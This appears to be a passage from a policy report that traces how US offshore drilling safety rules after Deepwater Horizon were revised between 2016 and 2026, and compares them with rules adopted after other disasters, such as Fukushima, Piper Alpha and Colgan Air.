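A blowout preventer is a stack of heavy valves at the top of a well, and the drill pipe runs through it. If oil or gas starts forcing its way up, the crew closes the valves. Some of the valves are rams, steel blocks that hydraulic pressure drives in from the sides. Pipe rams close around the pipe, while shear rams cut through it and seal the well. If a preventer on the seabed loses its connection to the rig, emergency systems should close the shear rams automatically, using fluid stored under pressure in bottles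 called accumulators.

The department issued its first new drilling rules in October 2010, but its fullest response came six years after the blowout. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the safety half of the old agency, published the well control rule on April 29, 2016. BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2016) gathered requirements from several parts of the regulations into one place and added new ones. Among other things, companies had to:

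- fit seabed preventers with two shear rams, each able to cut whatever was in the well;
- hold the pipe in position between the cutting blades;
- test the preventer under pressure every 14 days in most cases;
- watch data from the well in real time from shore;
- have an inspection firm that BSEE had approved certify the equipment, and send in a yearly report on its mechanical condition;
- investigate any failure of a preventer within 120 days.

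The rule also set a default safety margin for the weight of drilling mud, the heavy fluid that holds back oil and gas. Mud that is too light lets oil and gas into the well, and mud that is too heavy cracks the rock. BSEE required a margin of half a pound per gallon unless it approved a smaller one.

Most of the rule took effect in July 2016, but companies had more time for the expensive parts. They had to monitor wells from shore starting in April 2019, fit the second shear ram by April 2021, and meet the pipe-positioning requirement by May 2023. President Trump ordered a review of the rule in April 2017, so BSEE was reconsidering several duties before companies had to comply with them.

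### The waivers

BSEE had reportedly granted 1,700 waivers by May 2019, but the figure is hard to interpret because the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program mentions it in one line and gives no breakdown. BSEE's own records show 305 new wells between August 2016 and March 2018. At that pace, companies would have drilled about 500 wells by May 2019, which would mean roughly three or four waivers per well. The true figure for new wells could be lower, because some of the waivers may have covered repairs and other work on existing wells.

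The margin for drilling mud is better documented. BSEE approved a margin below half a pound per gallon for 32 of the 305 wells, about one in ten. The rule allowed companies to request a smaller margin, so those approvals don't show that the bureau ignored its own requirement.

Waivers also gave BSEE a reason to change the rule. The bureau reviewed its past exceptions when it drafted the revision, and its fact sheet, *Blowout Preventer Systems and Well Control Rule* (2019), lists fewer requests for exceptions among the benefits. An agency that keeps granting the same exception can eventually write it into the rule. This may be a sensible correction, since parts of the 2016 rule were unclear enough that BSEE had to post about 100 answers to companies' questions. But if BSEE had granted exceptions too easily, the revision made that leniency permanent. Nobody can tell which happened without knowing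 what the 1,700 waivers were for.

### The 2019 revision

BSEE proposed its changes in May 2018. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade body, had asked it to drop every requirement stricter than API 53, the institute's own standard for blowout preventers. BSEE received more than 118,000 comments, and a large majority opposed the changes. Over 117,000 of the comments followed form letters.

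The comments made a difference. According to BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2019), the final revision, the bureau backed away from three of its own proposals:

- It had wanted to let the two shear rams share the cutting, so that one could handle wire and the other thick pipe. Commenters replied that if either ram failed, the other might not be able to cut what was in the well. BSEE kept the requirement that each ram can do the whole job.
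- It had wanted to remove the requirement to position the pipe. It kept the requirement but let companies meet it with specially shaped blades, without a separate mechanism.
- It had wanted to stop specifying that the emergency systems' accumulators be on the seabed. Commenters pointed out that BSEE had not explained how the systems would then work after losing their connection to the surface. BSEE kept them there.

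All three concern whether a preventer can cut the pipe and seal the well in an emergency, which the Deepwater Horizon's failed to do. A bureau determined to give the industry what it wanted could have ignored the objections and argued about them in court later. The notice-and-comment process is slow, but here it protected the most important parts of the rule.

BSEE also stopped approving inspection firms and let companies use any independent third party that met its qualifications. It reasoned that most of the firms seeking approval would have been the ones already doing the work. The Project On Government Oversight replied that approval gave inspectors some protection from their own customers. In 2016, Interior's inspector general had reported on complaints about one inspection firm, including an account of managers signing documents that an engineer had refused to sign. These were allegations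 from people the inspector general did not name, but they describe a weakness in a system where the company that needs the certificate pays the inspector.

The bureau also dropped the yearly report on the blowout preventer's condition, which it considered redundant. A thorough report might have revealed the unrecorded plumbing change on the Deepwater Horizon, although an inspector working from the wrong diagrams could have missed it.

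Companies still had to monitor wells from shore but could now design their own methods for doing so. They had 120 days to begin a failure investigation, whereas the 2016 rule had given them 120 days to complete it. A company that lost drilling mud into the rock could decide whether to drill ahead by following API guidance, which the institute can write without its usual consensus process. BSEE also delayed the shear-ram requirement for new preventers on floating production platforms by two years, to April 2021.

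The change to pressure testing was closer to an exchange. With BSEE's approval, companies could test every 21 days instead of every 14, but they had to monitor the blowout preventer continuously with sensors and send the bureau quarterly reports. Companies argued that frequent testing wears out the equipment. Opponents said BSEE had considered and rejected the longer interval in 2016 and had no new data. BSEE replied that its 2016 decision had also rested on very little data. That is a fair point, but it is an equally good reason to gather data before changing the interval.

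Some changes made the rule stricter. The Department of the Interior's *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout Preventer and Well Control Regulations* (2019) mentions a limit on the number of connection points, each of which can leak, and a new fitting that lets a remotely operated vehicle close the preventer faster.

BSEE defended the revision by checking it against 424 recommendations from 26 reports on the disaster and finding that no change contradicted any of them. But the bureau was evaluating its own revision, and a change can reduce protection without contradicting a recommendation. Environmental groups sued in June 2019, arguing that BSEE had disregarded the evidence behind the original rule.

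### What came back in 2023, and the 2026 proposal

President Biden ordered a review of the 2019 revision on his first day in office, and BSEE finished a new version in August 2023. BSEE's *Interior Department Finalizes Well Control Rule to Strengthen Offshore Safety Standards* (2023) describes the 2019 rule as having weakened certain safety provisions and lists seven changes. Preventers again had to be able to close and seal the well at the highest pressure the company expected, with some exceptions. Companies had to send failure data to BSEE as well as to an outside data collector, begin failure investigations within 90 days, and submit the inspectors' qualifications with their permit applications. If BSEE could not attend a test, companies had to send it the results within 72 hours. The other two changes dealt with remotely operated vehicles and replacing old preventers on floating platforms.

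None of the seven brought back approved inspection firms, the yearly report or the detailed monitoring requirements. The Biden administration had the legal power and a political reason to restore them. Its failure to do so suggests that officials thought these requirements were not worth another fight, or that BSEE's staff had come to agree that they added little.

Trump ordered another review on his first day back in office, and BSEE proposed three changes in February 2026. Companies would no longer have to send failure reports to BSEE if the agency had designated someone else to collect them. They would have 120 days to begin a failure investigation, as in 2019, instead of 90. They would also keep inspectors' qualifications on file and produce them only if BSEE asked. BSEE says in the Federal Register (2026) that the extra 30 days would spare companies from having to bring a blowout preventer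 to the surface early.

BSEE estimated that these changes would save the whole industry $434,412 over ten years, or about $43,000 a year. Savings that small suggest the proposal mostly affects paperwork. Any risk would come from slower investigations, and companies were already falling short on those. The Project On Government Oversight found that when failures forced companies to pull up the preventer in 2017, they sent only 12 of the 18 failed components ashore for analysis. BSEE had expected a root cause analysis every time.

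The comment period closed on March 25, 2026. Neither BSEE nor the bureau that replaced it appears to have issued a final rule since, so the 2023 version still applies.

The table follows the requirements that changed most.

| Requirement | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two shear rams | Each able to cut everything in the well | Same | Same, and also applies when an old floating platform replaces its whole preventer | Same |
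| Inspectors | Firms that BSEE approves | Independent third parties | Third parties, with qualifications sent to BSEE | Third parties, with qualifications on request |
| Yearly report on condition | Yes | No | No | No |
| Onshore monitoring | Detailed requirements | Company's own approach | Company's own approach | Company's own approach |
| Pressure tests | Every 14 days | 14 days, or 21 with approval | Same as 2019 | Same as 2019 |
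| Failure investigation | Carry out within 120 days | Begin within 120 days | Begin within 90 days | Begin within 120 days |

The 2016 rule had 342 provisions. According to the department's press release, the 2019 revision left 274 of them unchanged, changed 68 and added 33. According to the published rule, the revision changed or added to 71. On either count, about four fifths of the provisions survived intact, and no later change has weakened them. Some of the changes to the other fifth were clarifications or stricter requirements, so BSEE weakened well under a fifth of the provisions, and in 2023 it restored some of what it had weakened.

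Most of the equipment requirements remain, but fewer people outside the drilling company now have to check the equipment. This loss is hard to measure by counting provisions. A blowout preventer that nobody has inspected properly may have two excellent shear rams but also a miswired valve, like the one reportedly found on the Deepwater Horizon's preventer.

The rule has shifted with the presidency, and presidents of both parties have reviewed it after taking over from the other party, in 2017, 2021 and 2025. Each rewrite has changed less than the one before. The rule seems more likely to be settling into a version both parties can accept than to be disappearing.

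### Splitting the regulator and rejoining it

The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service in 1982, after congressional hearings about inefficiency, to lease the seabed, collect the royalties and regulate safety. The presidential commission found in 2011 that combining leasing and safety had caused ["internal tensions and a confusion of goals"] and made the agency more open to outside pressure, according to Northey and Stevenson's *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (2026), an E&E News report. Britain had separated offshore safety from licensing after the Piper Alpha platform fire of 1988.

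Secretary Salazar's order of May 2010, which he amended that June and again in August 2011, divided the agency in stages. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing, BSEE took over safety, and a separate office collected the revenue.

The split had at least one practical benefit. Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years and was briefly acting head of the leasing bureau, told reporters that having a separate safety bureau (BSEE) automatically put a safety official in the secretary's regular meetings with department heads. Before the split, offshore safety had mostly come up after an accident. But in 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, published a report titled *Interior's BSEE Restructuring Has Not Addressed Long-standing Oversight Deficiencies*.

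Ryan Zinke, Trump's first interior secretary, publicly considered reuniting the bureaus in 2017 but did not do it. Doug Burgum, interior secretary in Trump's second term, announced the merger in April 2026 and signed the order creating the Marine Minerals Administration on July 10. The Interior Department gave four main reasons:

- The two bureaus duplicated each other's management, computer systems and support staff, and already shared offices in New Orleans, California, Alaska and the Washington area.
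- Reviews of the disaster had mainly blamed failures by the companies, not the way the department organised its regulators.
- The department had since written the safety reforms into its regulations, where they remain.
- The office that collects royalties would stay independent, so the merger would not revive that conflict of interest.

Burgum's order also says the merger will help advance the administration's priorities of "energy dominance" and critical minerals.

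Critics replied that the department was recreating the arrangement that had failed. Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reported warnings from Democrats, environmentalists and people who had investigated the old agency. Juliette Kayyem, whom Obama had put in charge of the national incident command during the spill, said that when one agency handles both licensing and safety, the push to issue licences starts to overwhelm safety. Andrew Hartsig of the Ocean Conservancy made the same argument about the agency's culture.

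The department is right that mistakes by BP and Transocean caused the blowout, but that doesn't answer the commission's complaint that the regulator had failed to stop them. The approval of BP's walrus plan is a good example of that failure. The independent royalty office is a better argument, since it preserves one of the two separations made after the disaster. But the merger undoes the other, between leasing and safety, which was the one the commission cared about in the finding above.

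Cruickshank thought a merged agency could still prioritize safety if its leaders wanted to, though the split had made this a little easier. That seems the fairest reading. The merger removes a safeguard that did not depend on leaders choosing to put safety first, and how much this matters will depend on who runs the agency.

The cuts in staff may matter more than the merger. The two bureaus together employed 1,500 people under Biden and about 1,000 in 2026, and the administration has proposed reducing that to 874. Its 2027 budget would cut funding by 42 percent, partly by ending work on renewable energy, which accounts for few inspections. The head of BSEE's Alaska office warned in a public comment that his staffing had fallen "below sustainable levels". The administration put him on leave after the comment made the news. The department counted about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures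 in 2025, roughly nine for each structure it oversees. Without comparable figures for earlier years, that count can't show whether inspections have become fewer or less thorough. If inspections do decline in either way, BSEE's rules will weaken in practice even if their text stays the same.

The Department of the Interior's *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration* promises that the merger will bring "No Regulatory Rollbacks". The order itself transferred every regulation to the new bureau intact, but 24 days after Burgum signed it, the bureau announced a proposal to loosen the Arctic drilling rules.

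Because Salazar had made the split by secretarial order, Burgum could reverse it about three months after announcing the merger. BSEE finalized its revision of the well control rule in 2019, a year after proposing it, and had to drop several of the proposed changes.

Yet the split lasted about fifteen years, while BSEE began revising the well control rule within two. James Noe, a lobbyist for the offshore industry, said that the industry had not found the split "inherently objectionable" and that the merger was not its idea. If he is right, companies had little to gain from reversing the split, whereas the well control rule cost them money every time they drilled. That would help explain why the split lasted longer, even though a secretarial order is easy to reverse. A future secretary could split the agency again as quickly as it was merged, but rebuilding a staff that has shrunk by a third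 would take longer.

### Relief rigs in the Arctic

The department also adopted a rule in 2016 for exploratory drilling in the Beaufort and Chukchi seas, off northern Alaska. It drew on the lessons of Deepwater Horizon and, as Schuler (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*, on Shell's failed drilling campaigns there in 2012 and 2015.

Its most expensive requirement is the relief rig. If nothing else stops a blowout, the company has to drill a second well that meets the first one underground and pump in mud and cement. In the Arctic, winter ice can stop this work for months. A company drilling from a mobile rig must therefore keep a second rig close enough to drill a relief well, stop the blowout and seal both wells before the ice returns.

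The new bureau proposed to make the second rig optional. Alaska News' *Arctic drilling rule would make relief rig optional* (2026), an article that its publisher labels as AI-drafted, gives the fullest account of the terms. Instead of a second rig, a company could install a seabed device that a remotely operated vehicle would close. Companies that chose a second rig could wait longer before bringing it in. They would still have 45 days to kill a well but would no longer have to finish before the ice arrived. Some containment equipment would lose its seven-day deadline, but a capping stack, a heavy lid for the well, would still have to arrive within 24 hours.

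The proposal would also remove regulators' specific power to stop companies from discharging drilling mud near whaling grounds. The stated reason is that EPA permits already cover such discharges, but according to Alaska News, the permits for the area expired in 2017 and any new project would need a new one. Companies would no longer have to file a separate planning document before exploring. The department says the key information would move into another plan, but Alaska News found no replacement in the proposed text. However, the proposal would apply the Arctic rules to all federal planning areas that reach north of the Arctic Circle, including some they don't cover now.

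The department estimates that the whole package would save $161.3 million a year under its higher drilling scenario and give up $0.1 million a year in benefits. Nearly all the savings come from changing the relief rig requirement, and the department lists the benefits lost from that change as "Unquantified". The comparison therefore leaves out the requirement's main purpose, which is to shorten rare, very large spills.

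BP reported that the Deepwater Horizon disaster had cost it $65.8 billion by the end of 2017. Savings of $161 million a year would take about 400 years to cover that amount. Relief rigs would therefore be worth their cost if, once every 400 years, they prevented losses on that scale that the seabed device would not have prevented. This is only a rough illustration, because BP's total includes penalties, an Arctic spill could be much smaller or harder to clean up, and a relief rig limits a spill without preventing it. But the department's figures are not enough to determine whether relief rigs are worth their cost without an estimate of how often a second rig would be needed and how well the seabed device would work.

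The department says its changes draw partly on lessons from implementing the 2016 rule, but there can't be many. News From The States notes that companies have explored for oil in federal Arctic waters only sporadically, and Shell's last campaign ended before the rule existed. There has been little chance to see whether the requirement the department is loosening is useful or wasteful.

Environmental groups objected. Joseph Gordon of Oceana told Common Dreams that expanding drilling while weakening safety standards was "a recipe for catastrophe". He also accused the department of giving companies a pass on blowout preventers, but that overstates the proposal, which changes how companies monitor preventers and still requires them to have one. Local opinion is more divided. When the bureaus consulted Alaska Native tribes and corporations in 2018 and 2019, food security was the most common concern,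 but most of the corporations supported looser rules as an economic opportunity.

The first Trump administration made much the same proposal in December 2020, but the department ran out of time to finish a rule before the presidency changed hands, and the Biden administration withdrew the proposal in June 2021. The new proposal appeared on August 6, 2026. BSEE (2026) told tribes that comments would close on October 5, after 60 days, although the announcement had given 90. Alaska News reported 248 submissions by September 21. Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog on the industry, reported that the government's regulatory agenda gave no projected date for a final rule. The 2016 Arctic rule remains in force until a final rule replaces it. The department has more time than it did on its first attempt, but if it does not finish by January 2029, another president could withdraw the proposal again.

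### What Congress never passed

Presidents and secretaries could make all these changes because Congress never wrote the reforms into law. In July 2010 the House passed the CLEAR Act, which would have abolished the Minerals Management Service by statute, created separate bureaus in its place and removed the cap on an oil company's liability for economic damage from an offshore spill. The Senate never voted on it. If the act had become law, Burgum would have needed Congress to reunite leasing and safety.

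The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 limited a company's liability for damages to $75 million for each offshore spill, in addition to the full cost of cleanup. The limit does not apply if the company was grossly negligent or broke federal safety rules. The presidential commission recommended a much higher limit, but the Interior Department has raised it only to keep up with inflation, to about $134 million in 2014. BP agreed to pay claims above the limit and was large enough to survive doing so. A smaller company might refuse or go bankrupt, and the people it harmed would then have to rely on a federal fund or go uncompensated.

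The RESTORE Act, which Congress passed in 2012, sends most of the civil penalties from the spill to the Gulf Coast but does nothing to prevent another spill. BSEE still takes its authority from the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act of 1953, which Congress last revised substantially in 1978. In 2017 congressional negotiators encouraged BSEE to reconsider the well control rule, and the bureau cited this when it loosened the rule two years later. The budget law of 2025 then ordered more lease sales, including five more off Alaska by 2032, and left the Interior Department to oversee the extra drilling with its remaining staff.

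## What became of other rules written after disasters?

Dodd-Frank and the offshore drilling rules are both American, and large industries fought both, so they are a narrow basis for judging how long post-disaster rules last. The seven histories below are more varied. They are a deliberate mix of rules that governments eased, delayed or kept, so the share that lasted can't be used to estimate how often such rules last in general. Fukushima has three rows in the table because three countries responded to it differently.

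| Disaster | Requirement | Main dates | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| West, Texas, 2013 | Extra accident prevention at chemical plants | Adopted 2017, mostly rescinded 2019, largely restored 2024 | In force, but most duties start in May 2027 and EPA has proposed cuts |
| Lac-Mégantic, 2013 | Electronic brakes on oil trains | Adopted 2015, withdrawn 2018 | Gone |
| Fukushima, 2011 (US) | Emergency equipment for extreme events | Orders in 2012, reduced rule in 2019 | In force |
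| Fukushima, 2011 (Germany) | Closure of all reactors | Law in 2011, last closures in 2023 | Complete |
| Fukushima, 2011 (Japan) | Stricter safety standards and an age limit for reactors | Standards in 2013, age limit loosened in 2023 | Standards in force, reactors restarting |
| Chatsworth, 2008 | Automatic train control | Law in 2008, deadline moved from 2015 to 2018 and then 2020 | In operation |
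| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | Double hulls for oil tankers | Law in 1990, phased in until 2015 | In force |
| Piper Alpha, 1988 | Safety cases for offshore platforms | Adopted 1992, revised 2005 and 2015 | In force |
| Colgan Air, 2009 | 1,500 flight hours for airline pilots | Law in 2010, agency rule in 2013 | In force |

### Chemical plants after West, Texas

On April 17, 2013, a fire at the West Fertilizer Company detonated the ammonium nitrate stored there. EPA's accident programme covered the plant, but only because of its tanks of ammonia, which did not explode. Ammonium nitrate is not on the programme's list of chemicals, and EPA did not add it in 2017 or in either later rewrite. A site whose only dangerous chemical was ammonium nitrate would have had no duties under even the strictest version of the rule.

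President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety in August 2013. According to EPA, the agency asked for ideas in July 2014, began consulting small businesses in November 2015 and published a proposal in March 2016. Two months later, federal investigators announced that someone had set the West fire deliberately. Industry groups cited this finding when they asked EPA in early 2017 to reconsider the rule. Arson would explain how the fire began, but not why the plant kept tons of explosive fertilizer in a wooden building near a school and a nursing home.

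The most ambitious part of the 2017 rule, the safer technology analysis, required refineries, paper mills and chemical manufacturers to consider whether they could switch to less dangerous substances or processes. EPA rescinded this requirement in 2019, along with the outside audits and much of the public disclosure. It still required facilities to coordinate with local emergency services and, in modified form, to hold emergency exercises.

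The 2024 rule went further than the one it revived by requiring plants, in certain cases, to install safeguards as well as study them. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), which proposes cutting the rule again, estimates net savings of about $240 million a year. Almost $170 million of this would come from companies not having to install the safeguards. Dropping the audits would save at most $7.5 million, so cost alone is a weak reason for getting rid of them.

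The proposal would keep the safer technology analysis only for some newly built processes. It would also remove a 2024 provision on workers' authority to stop unsafe work and would no longer require companies to record why they rejected a safety recommendation.

*RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a briefing by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, reports that a group of trade associations asked EPA in January 2025 to shut down its public website on chemical hazards immediately. EPA's proposal would instead make the website the main source of information for people living nearby, and plants would no longer have to answer most requests themselves. Residents could lose some detail, but they could get the rest without asking a company.

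EPA received about 31,000 comments, and the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule in late 2026. The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda still listed the rule at the proposal stage. Thirteen states and the Arizona legislature had sued over the 2024 rule, but the court put their case on hold in March 2025 at EPA's request.

Most of the 2024 duties begin on May 10, 2027. EPA has said it wants to finish before then to avoid disrupting companies that are relying on the existing dates, and it has asked whether any have already spent money on compliance. If it finishes on time, most of the requirements it first adopted in 2017 will have become law twice without ever taking effect.

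### Electronic brakes after Lac-Mégantic

The brakes on an ordinary freight train respond to a drop in air pressure that travels from car to car. Electronically controlled pneumatic brakes respond to an electronic signal that reaches every car at once, so the train stops in a shorter distance. In May 2015 the US Transportation Department required them on trains that had at least 70 loaded tank cars of flammable liquid and ran faster than 30 miles an hour. The deadline was January 2021 for trains carrying the most flammable liquids and May 2023 for the rest.

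These brakes would probably have made little difference at Lac-Mégantic. The train was parked with nobody on board and rolled into the town because a crew member had not secured it properly. Canadian investigators listed this among nearly 20 causes, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Regulatory Rollback Targets Safety Rules Prompted by Industrial Disasters* (2019). The case for the brakes was stronger for other derailments, where stopping the train sooner should keep more cars on the track.

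Labor unions supported the requirement, and the Association of American Railroads, the industry's main trade body, lobbied against it. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of Transportation Repeals Controversial Rail Brake Rule* (2017), the association argued that shorter stopping distances would prevent virtually no accidents. It also said that cars with special brakes would be hard to mix with the rest of the fleet. But two of the largest railroads, BNSF and Norfolk Southern, had earlier asked regulators for permission to run trial trains with the brakes.

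Congress left the requirement in place, but in a transport funding law of December 2015 it ordered new tests and a new cost-benefit analysis, and gave the department two years to decide whether the brakes were justified. The Government Accountability Office then found that some of the department's forecasts, including the number of oil cars and the rate of derailments, looked too high. Senator John Thune, a Republican who chaired the Senate committee that oversees railroads, said in Progressive Railroading's *USDOT opts to repeal ECP brake rulemaking* (2017) that a National Academies of Sciences review had found the case for choosing these brakes over other technologies incomplete and unconvincing.

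The department announced on December 4, 2017 that the brakes were not justified. The formal removal came in September 2018 in PHMSA's *Hazardous Materials* (2018), a notice from the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, which regulates dangerous cargo. It compares costs and benefits over 20 years:

| Forecast of oil traffic | Costs | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | $492 million | $198 million |
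| Flat | $376 million | $131 million |
| Falling | $275 million | $94 million |

The figures discount future money by 7 percent a year. A rate of 3 percent, which gives more weight to later benefits, raises the benefits in the highest forecast to $279 million, against costs of $524 million. Less than half of the benefits come from safer trains, and the rest are savings on fuel, wheels and inspections.

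Of the reversals in this section, the brake repeal has the strongest case for being the correction of a mistake. The department had new evidence, two outside bodies had criticised the original analysis, and the costs exceeded the benefits in every forecast. The weakest part of the case is the estimate of the damage the brakes would avoid. A derailment in a city could cost far more than the entire gap between costs and benefits, and an average based on recent accidents gives little idea of how likely such a derailment is. Opponents of the repeal would still need to show that electronic brakes would prevent one.

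PHMSA skipped the usual round of public comment on the repeal under the "good cause" exception. It reasoned that Congress had already set a procedure, that the public had commented on the revised analysis, and that the agency had no choice left to make. This was a reasonable use of the exception, although the department itself had made the decision that supposedly left the agency no choice.

No railroad ever had to fit the brakes, because the repeal came more than two years before the first deadline. The repeal left in place the 2015 rule's tougher standards for tank cars and its other speed and routing restrictions.

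In February 2023 a Norfolk Southern train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. More than three years later, Congress had not passed any rail safety law in response, according to the Office of Congressman Chris Deluzio's *Deluzio Statement on Advancing His ‘Railway Safety Act’ Through Must-Pass Transportation Bill*. In May 2026 a House committee added Deluzio's bill to a large transport package after President Trump endorsed it. The bill would require two-person crews, stronger inspections and better trackside detectors. The railroad association replied that 2025 had been the industry's safest year on several measures, according to FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*. A study of how long rules last would omit this case because the delay came before any rule existed.

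### Three responses to Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three of them melted down.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants in 2012 to keep portable pumps and generators ready for an event worse than their designers had planned for. Its staff then drafted a permanent rule that would have made plants protect this equipment against floods and earthquakes as large as those considered possible in the latest studies. In January 2019 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to remove that requirement, and the rest of the draft became a rule that August.

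Insurance Journal counts the 2019 rule among the Trump administration's rollbacks, and three of the five commissioners were Trump appointees. But the stricter version was only a draft, so plants kept their existing duties. The industry argued that storing pumps and generators in concrete bunkers was enough, without redesigning plants. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that the decision ignored the effect of climate change on flooding. His objection is strong because equipment meant for an extreme flood is of little use if the flood can reach it. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to overhaul its regulations, so the 2019 rule could change again.

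Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima meltdowns in March 2011. A government of Social Democrats and Greens had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power gradually, but Angela Merkel's government weakened it in 2010 by letting reactors run an average of 12 years longer. Merkel suspended the extension within days of the meltdowns. That summer parliament shut eight reactors for good and set closing dates for the other nine, the last at the end of 2022. The energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine led the government to keep the final three running until April 15, 2023.

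A delay of three and a half months over nearly 12 years is very small. Friedrich Merz, chancellor since 2025, has called the exit a mistake, but the owners are already dismantling the plants, so repealing the law would not bring the reactors back. Unlike most post-disaster rules, which require companies to do something every year, this one required an action that they could finish.

Japan at first cut nuclear power further, then brought some of it back. It had 54 reactors before the disaster, and by May 2012 all were idle. The government planned to end nuclear power by the 2030s, but the party that won the election that December dropped the plan. The first reactor to pass new safety standards restarted in August 2015, and 14 were running again by the end of 2024. An energy plan of February 2025 dropped a promise to depend on nuclear power as little as possible and set a target of generating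 about a fifth of Japan's electricity from it by 2040. In January 2026 TEPCO, the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi, restarted a reactor at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant.

Japan's nuclear safety rules have held up better than the opposition to nuclear power. A new regulator, independent of the ministry that promotes the industry, took over in 2012 and issued stricter standards the next year. It forced a reactor at the Sendai plant to close in 2020 because the owner missed a deadline for anti-terrorism facilities, and in 2024 it refused permission for a reactor at Tsuruga that may stand above an active fault. The 40-year limit on a reactor's life has weakened, however. Operators could already apply for 20 more years, and a 2023 law also lets them exclude some of the time a reactor spent shut down, so some reactors may run past the age of 60.

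Researchers could conclude that Japan's caution had nearly vanished by 2026 or that most of it remained, depending on whether they counted the reactors in operation or the requirements each one has to meet.

### Automatic train control after Chatsworth

On September 12, 2008, a commuter train ran a red signal in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The driver had been sending text messages. About a month later, Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act, which required railroads to install positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carry passengers or certain toxic gases. The system tracks a train's position and speed, calculates its stopping distance, and applies the brakes if the driver does not. Federal accident investigators had recommended a similar system for almost 40 years.

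Railroads had to develop much of the technology, get radio frequencies and put up thousands of antennas. They also won a narrower rule in 2012, when the Federal Railroad Administration, the safety regulator, dropped tests that could have kept some lines in the programme after they stopped carrying toxic gases and passengers. By 2015 most railroads were far behind. They warned that they would stop carrying passengers and dangerous chemicals at the deadline, because running trains without the system would break the law. That October Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that had made enough progress.

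In December 2017 an Amtrak train took a curve near DuPont, Washington, at more than twice the speed limit and derailed, killing three people. Investigators concluded that positive train control would have prevented the derailment. The system was not yet working on that line, although the original deadline had passed two years earlier.

On December 29, 2020, the Federal Railroad Administration announced that the system was operating, five years late, on all 57,536 miles of track that required it. A researcher who looked only at the legislation in 2016 would have seen a narrowed scope and a postponed deadline, and could easily have judged the mandate a failure. The chemical rule looked much the same on paper in 2018. One difference is that Congress gave the railroads new deadlines but kept the requirement.

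### Double hulls after Exxon Valdez

The tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required new tankers in US waters to have two hulls with a space between them, so a ship could tear its outer hull without losing its cargo. A second hull would probably have reduced the Exxon Valdez spill, though not prevented it.

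The Act set a schedule for retiring existing single-hulled tankers according to their age and size. It started in 1995 and ended for most ships by 2010, though some could keep unloading at offshore ports and in designated areas at sea until January 1, 2015. Congress kept to the schedule, so the requirement took full effect after nearly 25 years.

Other countries adopted much the same policy. In 1992 the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency that regulates shipping, required double hulls on new tankers but allowed an alternative design with a horizontal deck through the middle of the tanks, which the United States did not accept. After the tankers Erika and Prestige sank off France and Spain in 1999 and 2002, European governments pushed for single-hulled ships to retire sooner, and the rule was tightened at a stage when many others were weakening.

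### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

An explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on July 6, 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and made 106 recommendations in 1990. The government accepted them all. In 1991 it moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator.

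Cullen's main proposal became law in 1992. The operator of each platform must write a safety case, a document that identifies everything that could cause a major accident and explains how the company controls it. HSE has to accept the case before the platform can operate. The American well control rule specifies which equipment companies must use, whereas under a safety case the company must show that its own arrangements are good enough. New technology is therefore less likely to make a safety case outdated, but an overworked regulator can accept a weak one.

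Britain has rewritten the regulations twice. In 2005 it stopped requiring companies to resubmit the safety case every three years and instead made them review it thoroughly at least every five. Officials then scrutinized safety cases less often, which is a weakening in the sense used here, although the change also saved companies and HSE a good deal of repetitive paperwork. The 2015 version implemented a European directive that followed Deepwater Horizon, and extended the system to environmental damage. The central requirement has lasted more than three decades, through several changes of government.

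### Flight hours after Colgan Air

Colgan Air flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo, New York, on February 12, 2009, killing 50 people. The captain reacted to a stall warning by pulling the nose up, when he should have lowered it. In 2010 Congress required every airline pilot to hold the highest grade of licence, which takes 1,500 hours of flying. Until then an airline could hire a co-pilot with about 250 hours.

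Both Colgan pilots had flown more than 1,500 hours, so the requirement would not have kept either out of the cockpit. Like the electronic brakes rule, it was only loosely connected to the accident that prompted it, but it has lasted much longer. Supporters point out that American airlines went almost 16 years without another crash on that scale, until a collision over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025. But the 2010 law also changed pilot training, and regulators tightened the rules on fatigue, so the record can't show how much the hours requirement contributed.

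The 2010 law let the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) count some academic training towards the total. The agency's 2013 rule accepts 750 hours from military pilots and 1,000 from graduates of approved university courses. Regional airlines, which hire most new pilots, say that the requirement makes it hard to find enough pilots and that hours spent towing banners or circling an airfield teach little about flying a jet. Republic Airways asked the FAA in 2022 to accept 750 hours from graduates of its own academy, and the agency refused. A House bill in 2023 would have given more credit for time in a simulator, but Congress left the change out of the law it passed in 2024.

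Bryan Bedford, who ran Republic when it made that request, became head of the FAA in July 2025. He cannot remove the 1,500-hour requirement because it is in the statute. He could try to widen the exceptions through a new agency rule, but the FAA would have to find that the credited training makes pilots safer than the flying it replaces.

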